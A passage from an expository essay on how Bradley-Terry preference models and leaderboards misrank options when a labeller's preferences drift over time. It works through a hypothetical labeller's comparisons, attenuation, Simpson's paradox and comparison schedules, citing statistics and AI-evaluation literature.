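Then convert back to log-odds. A small change in probability changes the log-odds by that amount divided by the slope σ′(μ). For the logistic function, σ″(μ)/σ′(μ) equals 1 − 2σ(μ), which is −tanh(μ/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1. So

d* ≈ μ − (v/2)·tanh(μ/2)

For differences of 1.5 and 0.5 with equal shares, μ is 1 and v is 0.25. The approximation gives 0.942, and the exact limit is 0.945. Drift of this size hardly matters to someone who only wants the average. Doubling the gap makes the correction four times as large, because v depends on the square of the gap. For differences of 2 and 0, the approximation is still usable, giving 0.77 when the exact limit is 0.80.

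The approximation is inaccurate for Ruth's formal and casual answers. With equal shares, μ is 1 and v is 4, and the approximation gives 0.08 when the limit is 0.45. With a first-year share of 0.3, it gives +0.03 when the limit is −0.10, so even the sign is wrong.

The correction pulls the limit towards zero, whichever option is ahead on average. With equal shares, the exact limit also lies between zero and the average whenever the average isn't zero. The pull is stronger when the gap between the two differences is wider. Differences of 6 and −4 have the same average as 3 and −1, but their limit is only 0.03.

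If the differences in the two years are +2 and −2, with equal shares, their average is zero and so is the limit. Ruth picks her favourite 88 per cent of the time in each year, but her favourite switches, so the pooled win rate is 50 per cent. The limit would also be zero for +0.1 and −0.1, or for +10 and −10. As with the brief and detailed answers, the fitted model implies that Ruth was indifferent, though she had a preference in both years.

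### The same shrinkage in logistic regression

Statisticians and economists studied this shrinkage, which they call attenuation, decades before reward models existed. It occurs when a logistic regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome.

Ruth's file fits their setup. Suppose the screen shows the formal answer on the left in a random half of the comparisons. The outcome is whether she picks the left answer, and the explanatory variable T is +1 if that answer is the formal one and −1 if it is the casual one. The log-odds of picking the left answer are T times the utility difference, so the Bradley-Terry fit estimates the coefficient of T. The omitted variable is the year. With equal shares, the year shifts the log-odds by +2 or −2 from T·μ, and the two shifts are equally likely whichever side the formal answer is on.

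In ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable that is unrelated to the included ones makes the estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. In logistic regression, leaving out a relevant variable causes bias even if it is independent of the included one, as Lee (1980) showed in *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*. According to the history in Cramer (2005), *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, Lee's 1982 journal version mentions in passing that the bias in a two-outcome model is towards zero, and Yatchew and Griliches gave the first straightforward derivation in 1985. Medical statisticians studied the problem separately. Gail and colleagues analysed it for randomized trials in 1984, and Neuhaus and Jewell (1991) showed in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* that the direction of the bias depends on the shape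 of the curve connecting the explanatory variables to the outcome.

The derivation by Yatchew and Griliches treats a choice as the sign of a hidden score, made up of a systematic part and random noise. A logistic model fixes the variance of the noise at π²/3, about 3.29. An omitted variable adds its own variance v to the noise, but the model still assumes 3.29, so the coefficients have to shrink to compensate. The factor is

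1 / √(1 + v/3.29)

For Ruth's equal shares, with v = 4, this factor is 0.67, well above the true ratio of 0.45. The formula doesn't account for the shape of the added noise. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, measured the effect of that shape in simulations of 3,000 observations, each repeated 100 times. The omitted variable always had a variance of 3.29, for which the formula predicts a factor of 0.70. The coefficient fell from 1.00 to 0.66 when the variable was normally distributed, and to 0.61 when it took two values with equal probability, the largest drop among the six distributions he tried. The two-valued case corresponds to two sharply different periods of equal size.

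The estimate would probably shrink less if the preference took many intermediate values. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (Matthews and Badi, 2014) derives a shrinkage factor of about 1/√(1 + 0.346·v) for normally distributed omitted variables, where v is the variance. If Ruth's utility difference had been normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, the limit would be about 0.65 instead of 0.45.

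Matthews and Badi also test the formula of Gail and colleagues, which is the small-drift approximation above applied to the two arms of a trial. They set the true treatment coefficient at 0.5 and compare the formula with a fit to two million simulated observations. When the omitted variables have a modest effect, the formula gives 0.408 and the fit gives 0.433. When each omitted coefficient is four times as large, the formula gives −0.970 and the fit gives 0.206. The formula then has the wrong sign, as the approximation did for Ruth, and makes a helpful treatment look harmful.

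The real limit can also have the opposite sign from the average, which ordinary attenuation doesn't explain. Attenuation shrinks a coefficient without reversing it if the omitted variable is independent of the included one. Unequal label shares break that condition. With a first-year share of 0.3, Ruth's average difference is 0.2. When the formal answer is on the left, the year adds 2.8 to the log-odds in 30 per cent of cases and subtracts 1.2 in the rest. When it is on the right, the year subtracts 2.8 in 30 per cent of cases and adds 1.2 in the rest. Both sets of shifts average zero, but their distributions differ, so the omitted variable depends on T.

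Whether to call the shrinkage a bias depends partly on the question being asked. Epidemiologists call the odds ratio, the factor by which a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome, non-collapsible. According to Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, it is well established that adjusting an odds ratio for a risk factor can change it even without confounding. *Making apples from oranges* gives an extreme example in which a treatment multiplies every patient's odds by 10, while a background characteristic shifts their log-odds by anything from −10 to 10, with all values equally likely. Averaging the probabilities over all patients gives an odds ratio of only about 1.6, which correctly describes the trial as a whole. The paper therefore treats 10 and 1.6 as different quantities, not as a good and a bad estimate of the same one.

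Ruth's limit of 0.45 is correct in the same sense, because it gives the right win rate for a label drawn at random from the whole file. In Cramer's simulations, omitting the two-valued variable likewise left the included variable's average effect on the outcome probability unchanged, at 0.121, even though its coefficient fell by two fifths. It is a mistake, however, to read 0.45 as a utility difference that Ruth had in either year.

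### Different histories, same limit

The pooled win rate lies between the win rates of the two periods, and σ is increasing, so the limit lies between d₁ and d₂. If both differences are positive, the limit is positive too, and it is never above their average weighted by each period's share of the labels.

Beyond that, the limit reveals very little about what happened. All of these histories lead to 0.45:

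| Utility differences, in order | Label shares | Average utility difference | Latest utility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 throughout | any | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3, then −1 | equal | 1.00 | −1 |
| −1, then 3 | equal | 1.00 | 3 |
| 1.17, then −10 | 0.8 and 0.2 | −1.06 | −10 |

In the last row, Ruth mildly prefers the formal answer for most of the data collection and then comes to detest it. The average and the latest difference both favour the casual answer, the latest by a wide margin, but the pooled fit still ranks the formal answer first.

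More labels wouldn't tell these histories apart, because all four give the formal answer a pooled win rate of 61 per cent. Shirali and colleagues state the corresponding result for populations, which is that nobody can learn the average utility from anonymous comparisons. They also find that with just a second label from each person, they can correct the fit for differences between people, at least approximately.

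Pairs of labels from the same year would similarly show that Ruth's preference changed. In the second row of the table, both labels in such a pair favour the formal answer 49 per cent of the time. If her preference had stayed at 0.45, this would happen 37 per cent of the time. Someone who had the dates could see the difference by counting, without fitting a model.

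## What changes when there are three or more options?

With two options, a fixed model can always match the pooled win rate. Three options make three pairs, but only two of the utility differences can vary independently, because the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The differences implied by each year's win rates can add up this way even when those implied by the pooled win rates don't, and then a fixed model can't match all three pooled win rates.

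Suppose Ruth, who was choosing between a formal and a casual answer, now also sees a plain one. She gives the same number of labels in both years, split equally among the three pairs each year.

| Answer | Utility in first year | Utility in second year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (formal) | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B (plain) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C (casual) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only her opinion of the formal answer changes. The difference between the formal and casual answers is 3 at first and then −1, as it was before the plain answer was added.

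### Why the log-odds stop adding up

| Pair | Win rate in first year | Win rate in second year | Pooled win rate | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1 |
| A over C | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.611 | 0.45 |

Within each year, A's log-odds over C equal A's log-odds over B plus B's log-odds over C. The sum is 2 + 1 = 3 in the first year and −2 + 1 = −1 in the second. In the pooled data, A's log-odds over B are 0 and B's over C are 1, but A's over C are 0.45 instead of 1. No three utilities can produce these win rates, so this mixture of two Bradley-Terry models is not a Bradley-Terry model.

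The log-odds fail to add up because of the same shrinkage that appeared with two options. The average utility differences do add up: they are 0 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. But pooling shrinks each pair's log-odds by a different amount. B over C stays at 1 because that difference never changed, and A over B stays at 0 because its average is already zero. A over C falls from 1 to 0.45. If A's utility had moved only half as far, from 2 to 0, A's log-odds over C would have been 0.80, and the sum would have been off by 0.20 instead of 0.55.

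One exception would be if Ruth's second-year utilities were the exact reverse of her first-year ones. Every pair would then tie in the pool, and a model with equal utilities would fit perfectly. But such exceptions are coincidences, and a small change to one utility would usually make the fit imperfect.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, test whether preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model by adding the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A for any three options. The total should be zero if they fit, but for Ruth's pooled data it is 0 + 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. They point out that preferences can fail the test even if they put the options in a consistent order. Ruth's do, since A and B tie and both beat C more than half the time. They also split the excess loss of a model trained on such data into a part that a larger network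 can remove and a part that depends on these totals. As long as the win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the second part has a minimum that a larger network can't lower.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits whenever the winning and losing answers are independent draws, given the prompt. If each year's labels met this condition, with one distribution of winners and one of losers, pooling the years would still make the winner and loser dependent, because the losing answer is evidence of which year the label came from. For example, a label on which the formal answer lost probably dates from the second year, and that changes which answer is likely to have won.

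*MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of this kind to model people who disagree, because earlier work found that a single reward function systematically underfits such data. Each subpopulation has its own Bradley-Terry model, and the proportions can vary from prompt to prompt.

With three periods, drift can produce what voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Suppose the utilities of (A, B, C) are (2, 1, 0), then (0, 2, 1), then (1, 0, 2), and the periods contribute equal shares of the data. In the pooled labels, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 52.7 per cent of the time, although Ruth had a consistent ranking in every period. The pooled fit gives all three answers the same utility. Two periods of equal size can't produce a cycle, because A then beats B in the pool exactly when A has the higher average utility, and averages can always be put in order.

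### Solving for the three utilities

Back to the two years. Fix C's utility at zero and write a and b for the other two. Every pair has the same weight, so the score equations for A and B are

σ(a − b) + σ(a) = 0.500 + 0.611

σ(b − a) + σ(b) = 0.500 + 0.731

The equation for C follows from these two. Solving them numerically gives a = 0.63 and b = 0.80.

| Pair | Pooled win rate | Fitted win rate | Pooled log-odds | Fitted utility difference |
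|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0 | −0.17 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.689 | 1 | 0.80 |
| A over C | 0.611 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Each predicted win rate is off by about four percentage points. The errors are the same size because the model must match each answer's total wins. If it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict too many for A against C by the same amount. This misfit lowers the log-probability per label by only about 0.004, compared with 0.20 for ignoring the year, so an undated file contains little sign of the drift.

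None of the three fitted differences matches its pair's own log-odds. The difference between B and C is the most surprising. Ruth preferred the plain answer to the casual one by exactly 1 in both years, and the labels comparing those two answers reflect this. The fit still estimates the difference at 0.80, because her opinion of the third answer changed.

The data give two estimates of the difference between B and C. The direct comparison gives 1. The indirect estimate, which adds B's log-odds over A to A's log-odds over C, gives 0.45. The model can have only one difference between B and C, so it settles between the two. The direct estimate counts for about twice as much because an error in the indirect one can be spread over two pairs. Weighting them two to one gives 0.82, close to the exact answer. Wills and colleagues use a general form of this approximation, in which scoring each option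 by its average log-odds against a randomly chosen option gives the least-squares fit.

A drifting third option can only shrink the estimate of a constant difference between two others, because indirect comparisons through it always underestimate that difference. If A's utility swung between enormously high and enormously low, A would win half its comparisons against every other option, and the estimated difference between B and C would fall from the correct value of 1 to 0.63. It would fall no further because the data would still include direct comparisons between B and C. Deleting every label involving A would bring the estimate back to 1.

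The fit also ranks B first, even though A and B have the same average utility and each wins exactly half of their comparisons with the other. B has more wins overall because the plain answer (B) beats the casual one (C) 73 per cent of the time, while the formal answer (A) beats it only 61 per cent of the time. If C is removed from the data, A and B tie again.

Changing opinions can also help an option. If we reverse the sign of every utility, A goes from −3 to 1, B stays at −1 and C stays at 0. All the win rates reverse too, and the fitted utilities become −0.63 for A, −0.80 for B and 0 for C. A and B still tie on average utility, but the fit now ranks A above B. Drift moves an option's fitted utility towards the middle of the group, so it can help an option that is behind as well as hurt one that is ahead.

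### The limit as a matrix-weighted average

For a single pair, the limit always lies between the differences in the two periods. The score equations show why that stops being true with three options. They require each option's prediction errors, added up over its opponents and over all periods, to cancel:

Σ λ_k · q_k · [ σ(d*) − σ(d_k) ] = 0, with the sum running over the option's opponents and over the periods

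Here d* is the fitted utility difference between the option and its opponent, and d_k is the true difference in period k. The label shares λ_k and pair frequencies q_k are as before, with every q_k equal to one third in Ruth's case. Now define s_k as the average slope of the logistic curve between d_k and d*:

s_k = [ σ(d*) − σ(d_k) ] / (d* − d_k)

If the two differences happen to be equal, s_k is simply the slope at that point. Either way, the bracket in the equation above equals s_k·(d* − d_k) exactly, with no approximation. So

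Σ λ_k · q_k · s_k · (d* − d_k) = 0

This is linear in the utilities apart from the slopes. To collect the equations for all options, build a matrix M_k for each period. Its diagonal entry for an option is the sum of λ_k·q_k·s_k over that option's opponents, and its off-diagonal entry for a pair is minus that pair's λ_k·q_k·s_k. Leave out the row and column of C, whose utility is fixed at zero. With u_k for the list of utilities in period k and u* for the limit,

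Σ M_k · (u* − u_k) = 0, and therefore u* = (Σ M_k)⁻¹ · Σ M_k · u_k

The limit is a weighted average of the period utilities, with matrices as weights. Each weight depends on how often people compared each pair and on the logistic curve's average slope between that period's utility difference and the fitted one. The curve is flatter at large differences, so a period in which Ruth felt strongly gets less weight. The limit u* can't be computed directly from this formula because the slopes depend on u*.

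*Matrix Weighting of Several Regression Coefficient Vectors* (James and Venables, 1993) studies averages of this form as a way to combine regression coefficients from several samples, and examines how much error comes from having to estimate the weights. The statistician chooses the weights in that problem, whereas the likelihood determines them in a pooled preference fit.

In Ruth's example, dividing the first year's matrix by the total gives these weights:

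| | A's first-year utility | B's first-year utility |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of A | 0.407 | −0.005 |
| Estimate of B | −0.051 | 0.504 |

The two years' weights add up to 1 in each diagonal entry and 0 in each off-diagonal entry. If each year's weight were a single number, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and B's estimate would be an average of its utilities in the two years, which are both 1. Instead, B's estimate also includes −0.051 times A's first-year utility and +0.051 times A's second-year utility. Since A's utility fell by 4, these terms lower B's estimate by about 0.20, which is the missing part of the difference between B and C.

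An option's estimated utility can therefore fall outside the range of its true values when another option's utility changes. The off-diagonal weights disappear if the matrices from different periods are proportional to each other. The matrices are nearly proportional when drift is small and the slopes barely change, and the limit is then close to the ordinary average of the utilities. The matrices also differ if the comparison schedule changes between periods, even if the slopes stay the same.

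### What equal comparison guarantees

The Bradley-Terry limit may get the sizes of the differences between options wrong, but Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that it ranks options by their average win rate when all pairs are equally common. This holds whether or not a Bradley-Terry model generated the data. They write about players and games, but the same proof applies to preferences between options.

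The proof takes a few lines. For any number x, let

F(x) = Σ σ(x − u_B), with the sum running over every option B

where the u_B are the fitted utilities. When x is the fitted utility of A, the sum includes A's comparison with itself, which adds σ(0) = ½. The rest of the sum is the number that the score equation for A sets equal to A's pooled win rates, so

F(u_A) = ½ + the sum of A's pooled win rates against the other options

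F is the same increasing function of x for every option, so one option has a higher fitted utility than another exactly when its average win rate is higher. In Ruth's data, the average win rates are 0.616 for B, 0.555 for A and 0.329 for C, and the fitted utilities are in the same order.

The full version of the theorem allows some options to appear more often than others, as long as the pairing is otherwise random. The average then gives more weight to the more common opponents. If some pairs are compared more often than they would be under random pairing, the options no longer share one function F, and the argument fails.

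Average win rate is, up to scaling, the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves the theorem in terms of the Borda count for labels with hidden context. Its proof also covers fits with a penalty on large utilities, which developers often add to keep estimates finite. The penalty adds to F a term proportional to x, and F still increases.

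The theorem implies that if A has a higher utility than B in every period, the fit ranks A above B, however the label shares divide and whatever the other options do. In every period, A beats each third option more often than B does, and A beats B more than half the time. Averaging over the periods preserves these inequalities, so A has the higher average win rate. Ruth prefers the plain answer to the casual one in every period, so the fit ranks the plain one higher however much her opinion of the formal one changes. The fit can still get the size of that preference wrong.

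Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any data with strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that the higher-ranked of two options does at least as well against every other option. They warn that a weaker order isn't enough. If A beats B more often than not, and both beat C, the fitted model may still rank B first.

Ruth's example shows this if A's first-year utility is raised from 3 to 3.1. A then has a higher average utility than B (1.05 against 1) and wins 50.5 per cent of their comparisons, but the fitted model still ranks B first, because B does much better against C than A does. For A to draw level in the model, its first-year utility would have to reach about 4.94. Its average would then be 1.97, almost twice B's, and it would win 55 per cent of its comparisons with B. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that such cases exist for labels without random noise. *Axioms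 for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) likewise finds that models fitted to pairwise data don't always follow the majority.

With many options, fitted utilities can differ greatly from average utilities. In a simulation for *Distributional Preference Learning*, the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility equal to their number. Options from 0.8 upwards have a utility of either twice their number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so their average utility also equals their number. The two results of the toss could stand for two equally long periods. Options near 1 have the highest average utility. But in the paper's model, where the option with the higher utility always wins, an option at 1 wins only 55 per cent of its comparisons, the same share as an option at 0.45, whose utility never changes. The fitted utilities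 closely followed the win rates and differed from the averages.

The paper also shows that the ranking agrees with average utility if, roughly, each option's departures from its own average are independent draws from one common distribution. Drift that randomly moves every option's utility to the same degree would come close to meeting this condition, but drift that affects only one kind of answer, such as a change in taste for formal answers, would not.

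### When options share features

The guarantee for unanimous orders assumes that the model can fit each option's utility separately. Reward models usually compute utility from an option's features instead, and such a model can reverse a preference that never changed.

Suppose Ruth judges answers on two features, whether they cite a source and how many examples they contain. A citation is worth 0.1 to her in both years. Each example is worth 3 in the first year and −1 in the second. In each year she compares every pair of four answers equally often: one with neither feature, one with only a citation, one with only a single example, and one with a citation and three examples. If a model must score answers by a weighted sum of the features, fitting it to all her comparisons gives a weight of 0.09 to each example and −0.08 to a citation. The model therefore ranks the answer with neither feature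 above the one with only a citation, although Ruth preferred the citation in both years.

The long answer, which has three examples and a citation, causes the change in order. It beats the bare answer only 53 per cent of the time, because Ruth nearly always picks it in the first year and nearly always rejects it in the second. An answer with a single example beats the bare answer 61 per cent of the time. In a weighted sum, three examples should score higher than one, so the fit accounts for the long answer's lower win rate by lowering the weight on citations. A model that gave each of the four answers its own utility would preserve the order.

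*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that when a reward model is linear in its features, a Bradley-Terry fit can violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that an option everyone prefers to another must rank above it (see also *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote and never places an option above one that everybody prefers to it. For preferences that change over time, "everybody" would mean every period, and enforcing the rule would require knowing each label's period.

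## How much depends on which pairs were compared when?

When preferences change, the ranking the model converges to depends on which pairs were compared when, as well as on the preferences themselves. The same labeller, with the same history of preferences, can produce opposite rankings under two comparison schedules, and one of those rankings can contradict a preference she held throughout.

In the earlier examples with several answers, Ruth compared every pair equally often in each period. Suppose she now judges three answers with these utilities:

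| Answer | Utility in first year | Utility in second year |
|---|---|---|
| A (formal) | 0 | 0 |
| B (plain) | 1 | 1 |
| C (casual) | −2 | 3 |

She prefers the plain answer to the formal one by 1 in both years, but the casual answer goes from her least favourite to her favourite. She compares A with C only in the first year and B with C only in the second, and she never compares A with B. A team would collect data like this if it tested each year's new style against the same reference answer.

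In the first year, A beats C 88.1 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. In the second year, B beats C 11.9 per cent of the time, for log-odds of −2. The model has two free utility differences to fit to two pairs, so it can match both win rates exactly. It sets A's utility 2 above C's and B's utility 2 below C's, which puts A 4 above B.

If we swap the schedule, so that B meets C in the first year and A meets C in the second, B's log-odds against C are 3 and A's are −3, and the fit ranks B above A by 6. Ruth's actual preference for B over A is 1 under both schedules.

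Write c₁ and c₂ for C's utility in the two years. Under the first schedule, the fitted difference between A and B is

(u_A − c₁) − (u_B − c₂) = (u_A − u_B) + (c₂ − c₁) = −1 + 5 = 4

The model has only one utility for C, so it adds the whole of C's rise to the estimated difference between A and B. Under the swapped schedule it subtracts the rise instead, and the difference is −1 − 5 = −6. In both cases the error is as large as C's drift. More labels collected in the same way would not reduce it. Knowing the date of each label would not reveal it either, because constant utilities of 2, −2 and 0 for A, B and C fit each year's labels perfectly.

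### Adding direct comparisons

Suppose Ruth also compares A with B in both years, and each of the three pairs supplies a third of the labels. B wins 73.1 per cent of its comparisons with A. The model can no longer match all three win rates, and its best fit has utilities of 0.20 for A, 0 for C and −0.20 for B.

| Pair | Pooled win rate | Fitted win rate | Pooled log-odds | Fitted utility difference |
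|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.269 | 0.599 | −1 | 0.40 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.550 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B over C | 0.119 | 0.450 | −2 | −0.20 |

A still ranks above B, by 0.40. The model predicts that A will win 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, but A wins only 27 per cent. Every prediction is off by 33 percentage points, compared with about four in the earlier three-option example.

The fit still ranks the options by average win rate, as it must when all pairs are equally common over the whole file. A averages 57.5 per cent, because it did so well against C, and B averages 42.5 per cent. But the earlier guarantee that an option preferred in every period ranks higher no longer holds, because it requires all pairs to be equally common within each period, and here they are not.

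With enough direct comparisons, B would come first. Let w be their share of all labels, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs. A wins 23.1 percentage points less than half of its comparisons with B and 38.1 points more than half of its comparisons with C. The two effects cancel when

0.231·w = 0.381·(1 − w)/2, so w = 0.45

The fit therefore ranks A and B correctly only when direct comparisons supply more than 45 per cent of the labels.

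### Simpson's paradox

The reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison has the same result in every group but the opposite result when the groups are combined. This can happen when the things being compared are spread differently across the groups.

A less extreme schedule shows this more clearly. Suppose A and B each meet C 1,000 times, but A does so mostly in the first year and B mostly in the second. The expected results, rounded to whole wins, are:

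| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins against C | 793 of 900 (88%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 798 of 1,000 (80%) |
| B's wins against C | 95 of 100 (95%) | 107 of 900 (12%) | 202 of 1,000 (20%) |

B does better than A in both years, but A has four times as many wins overall because most of A's comparisons took place while Ruth still disliked C. If these are the only labels, the pooled fit scores A 2.7 higher than B.

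Far less imbalance than this is enough to reverse the order. Without direct comparisons between A and B, A ranks first if more than about 54 per cent of its comparisons with C fall in the first year and the same share of B's fall in the second. If direct comparisons make up a third of the labels, the threshold rises to 82 per cent.

With two options, the limit at least gave the right win rate for a label drawn at random from the file. Here it matches neither the direct comparisons nor Ruth's preferences, because it ranks A first even though B won most of those comparisons in the pooled data and Ruth preferred B in both years.

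If Ruth had split her labels equally among the three pairs in each year, the fit would have put B above A by 0.74. This is less than the true difference of 1, because of the shrinkage described earlier, but the order is right. Keeping the mix of pairs the same throughout data collection therefore gives some protection against the effects of drift.

### Remedies that ignore the dates

If the data already exist, an analyst might try to correct for the schedule by weighting every pair equally. Equal weights make the limit independent of how often labellers compared each pair overall, but they don't change the pooled win rates, which still depend on when the comparisons took place.

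Weighting the pairs equally would not change the fit to either of Ruth's files. In the file with three pairs, the weights are already equal. In the file with two, the model matches both win rates exactly, whatever the weights. Equal weighting can even rank A and B wrongly when the ordinary fit ranks them correctly. If 60 per cent of the labels were direct comparisons of A and B, the ordinary fit would correctly put B ahead by 0.36, but equal weighting would put A back in front by 0.40.

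LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the Chatbot Arena rankings, already includes a correction of this general kind, a reweighting feature intended to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Such a feature can compensate for a model having few votes, but not for all of those votes coming from one period.

A second option is to replace the likelihood with another way of turning win rates into scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a score from the win probabilities without assuming that a Bradley-Terry model generated them. For each prompt, one version of the method finds the utilities whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds of every pair. It then averages these utilities over prompts. If a Bradley-Terry model is correct, the result is the average of its utilities. Otherwise, the target is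 still well defined, but it generally isn't the one that minimizes KL divergence.

With three options and one prompt, the least-squares utility of an option is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three. Ruth's pooled data give

u_A = (−1 + 2)/3 = 0.33

u_B = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33

With least squares, A leads by 0.67, more than in the Bradley-Terry fit. Least squares weights errors in the log-odds equally at every win rate, whereas the likelihood gives less weight to errors at very high or low win rates. The win rates against C, 88 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B, therefore have more influence on the least-squares fit.

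Frauen and colleagues also allow other scores. One is the average win rate, by which A leads B by 57.5 per cent to 42.5. Another is rank centrality, which scores each option by the share of time a person would spend on it if they kept switching between options, with a higher chance of moving to those that tend to beat the current one. With Ruth's pooled win rates, that person would spend 35 per cent of the time on A, 34 on B and 31 on C. All these methods start from the same pooled win rates and rank A first.

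The method assumes that the labels are independent draws from one distribution, that every pair has some chance of being compared on every prompt, and that, among comparisons on the same prompt, the choice of which pairs to label is unrelated to which answer people would prefer. It goes wrong here because Ruth's file breaks the last assumption. The year affects both the pairs she sees and the answers she likes.

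If the context included the year as well as the prompt, that condition would hold again. The method would calculate utilities for each year before averaging them, and B would lead by the correct amount, 1. But every pair would then need some chance of being compared in every year, and Ruth never compared B with C in the first year or A with C in the second.

### Fitting each period separately

Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each period requires a chain of comparisons that links all the options within that period, but not a comparison of every pair.

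The file with direct comparisons meets this condition. In the first year, Ruth compared A with both B and C, which gives utilities of 0, 1 and −2 for A, B and C. In the second year, she compared B with both A and C, which gives 0, 1 and 3. Fitting each year separately recovers her utilities exactly, whereas pooling the same labels gave the wrong order.

The original file, which has no direct comparisons between A and B, does not meet the condition. Its first year contains no information about B, and its second contains none about A. Fitting each year separately therefore leaves the difference between A and B undetermined. The pooled fit gives a difference of 4 only because it holds C's utility constant across the two years.

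An analyst who knew that only C had changed could instead list it as two options, one for each year, just as leaderboards list separate versions of a model. Direct comparisons of A and B from a single year would then be enough to recover B's lead. Without any direct comparisons, the options would form two unconnected groups, A with the first C and B with the second, and the data would again not determine the difference between A and B.

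A chain in every period is fairly easy to get if someone plans for it. With ten options, nine well-chosen pairs are enough, so a project could repeat those nine every month and choose its other comparisons freely. The repeated pairs would still need enough labels each month to give usable estimates, and each period must be short enough that preferences hardly change within it.

### Uneven matchmaking without drift

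The schedule can affect the order even without drift. Tang and colleagues construct an example with five players whose win probabilities never change. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60 per cent of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. The correct order is therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but no Bradley-Terry model fits all the win probabilities.

Only four pairs ever play, each in a quarter of the games:

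| Pair | Win rate of the first player | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 2 against 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 4 against 5 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 3 against 5 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

These pairs form a single chain with no loops, so the model fits them exactly and adds up the log-odds along the chain. If player 5 has a score of 0, player 3 gets 4.60 and player 2 gets 0.04 + 0.85 = 0.89. Player 3 scores high because it plays only the weakest opponent, which player 2 would beat just as often but never meets.

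A large sample can make a wrong ranking look certain. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and re-estimated the players' scores on 100 random resamples. The middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3.

In Ruth's case, a Bradley-Terry model was correct in each year, but no single one was correct for both years together. For the five players, nothing changes over time, but a Bradley-Terry model is wrong from the start. Either failure is enough to make the limit depend on the schedule.

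### How uneven are real schedules?

Real matchmaking is usually far from random, and strong competitors tend to meet other strong competitors. Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between opponents' ratings, which would be about zero if pairing were random. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 among 129 language models on Chatbot Arena.

There is less evidence that schedules and skills also change over time. For chess, the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the games in their original order and again from 100 random reorderings. The original ratings differed from the reordered ones, with a p-value of 0.01. The order of the games therefore matters, but the test can't show whether the players' skills or their opponents changed. The researchers also say that head-to-head results in sports such as tennis can change dramatically over the years, but they don't measure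 how often this happens.

On a leaderboard, the schedule of comparisons changes whenever a model arrives or leaves. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, states in its policy that public models typically have an equal chance of being sampled, with some adjustments, and that it may retire a model that is no longer accessible or has a newer version. Even if all available models were always sampled equally, the full vote history would be uneven, because a model retired in 2024 is never compared with one released in 2026.

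*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested the effect of retiring a model in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Most battles in the first phase used the first task, and most in the second phase used the other. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task but only 20 per cent on the second. When D retired after the first phase, B and C ended up higher in the final ranking, and A and D lower, than when all four models took part throughout.

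The mechanism is the same as in Ruth's file. If D had stayed, its results against B would have been roughly even overall. Because D was retired, B's early wins stayed in the data without later D wins to offset them. The simulation changed the tasks rather than the voters, but either change alters the win rates. The paper calls the ranking without retirement the true one, but that ranking also averages over both phases and may not describe how the models perform on current tasks.

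The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens. But retirement was very common. Of the 243 public models in the paper's audit, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Models also differed in how often they appeared while active. Individual models from Google and OpenAI reached as much as 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest share for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models and believed they were appearing too rarely.

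Arena disputes other parts of the paper. According to Arena's *Our Response*, testing 50 variants of a model before release raises its score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. New votes can't correct a retired model's score this way, because the model no longer takes part in battles.

Evidence from actual votes suggests the overall order is fairly robust. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For each pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they compared the log-odds from direct battles with the log-odds implied by results against those opponents. If a Bradley-Terry model is correct, direct log-odds should rise by 1 for every unit of implied log-odds, and for unrelated models they rose by 0.99. In Ruth's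 file, by contrast, direct comparisons put A behind B by 1, while comparisons through C put A ahead by 4.

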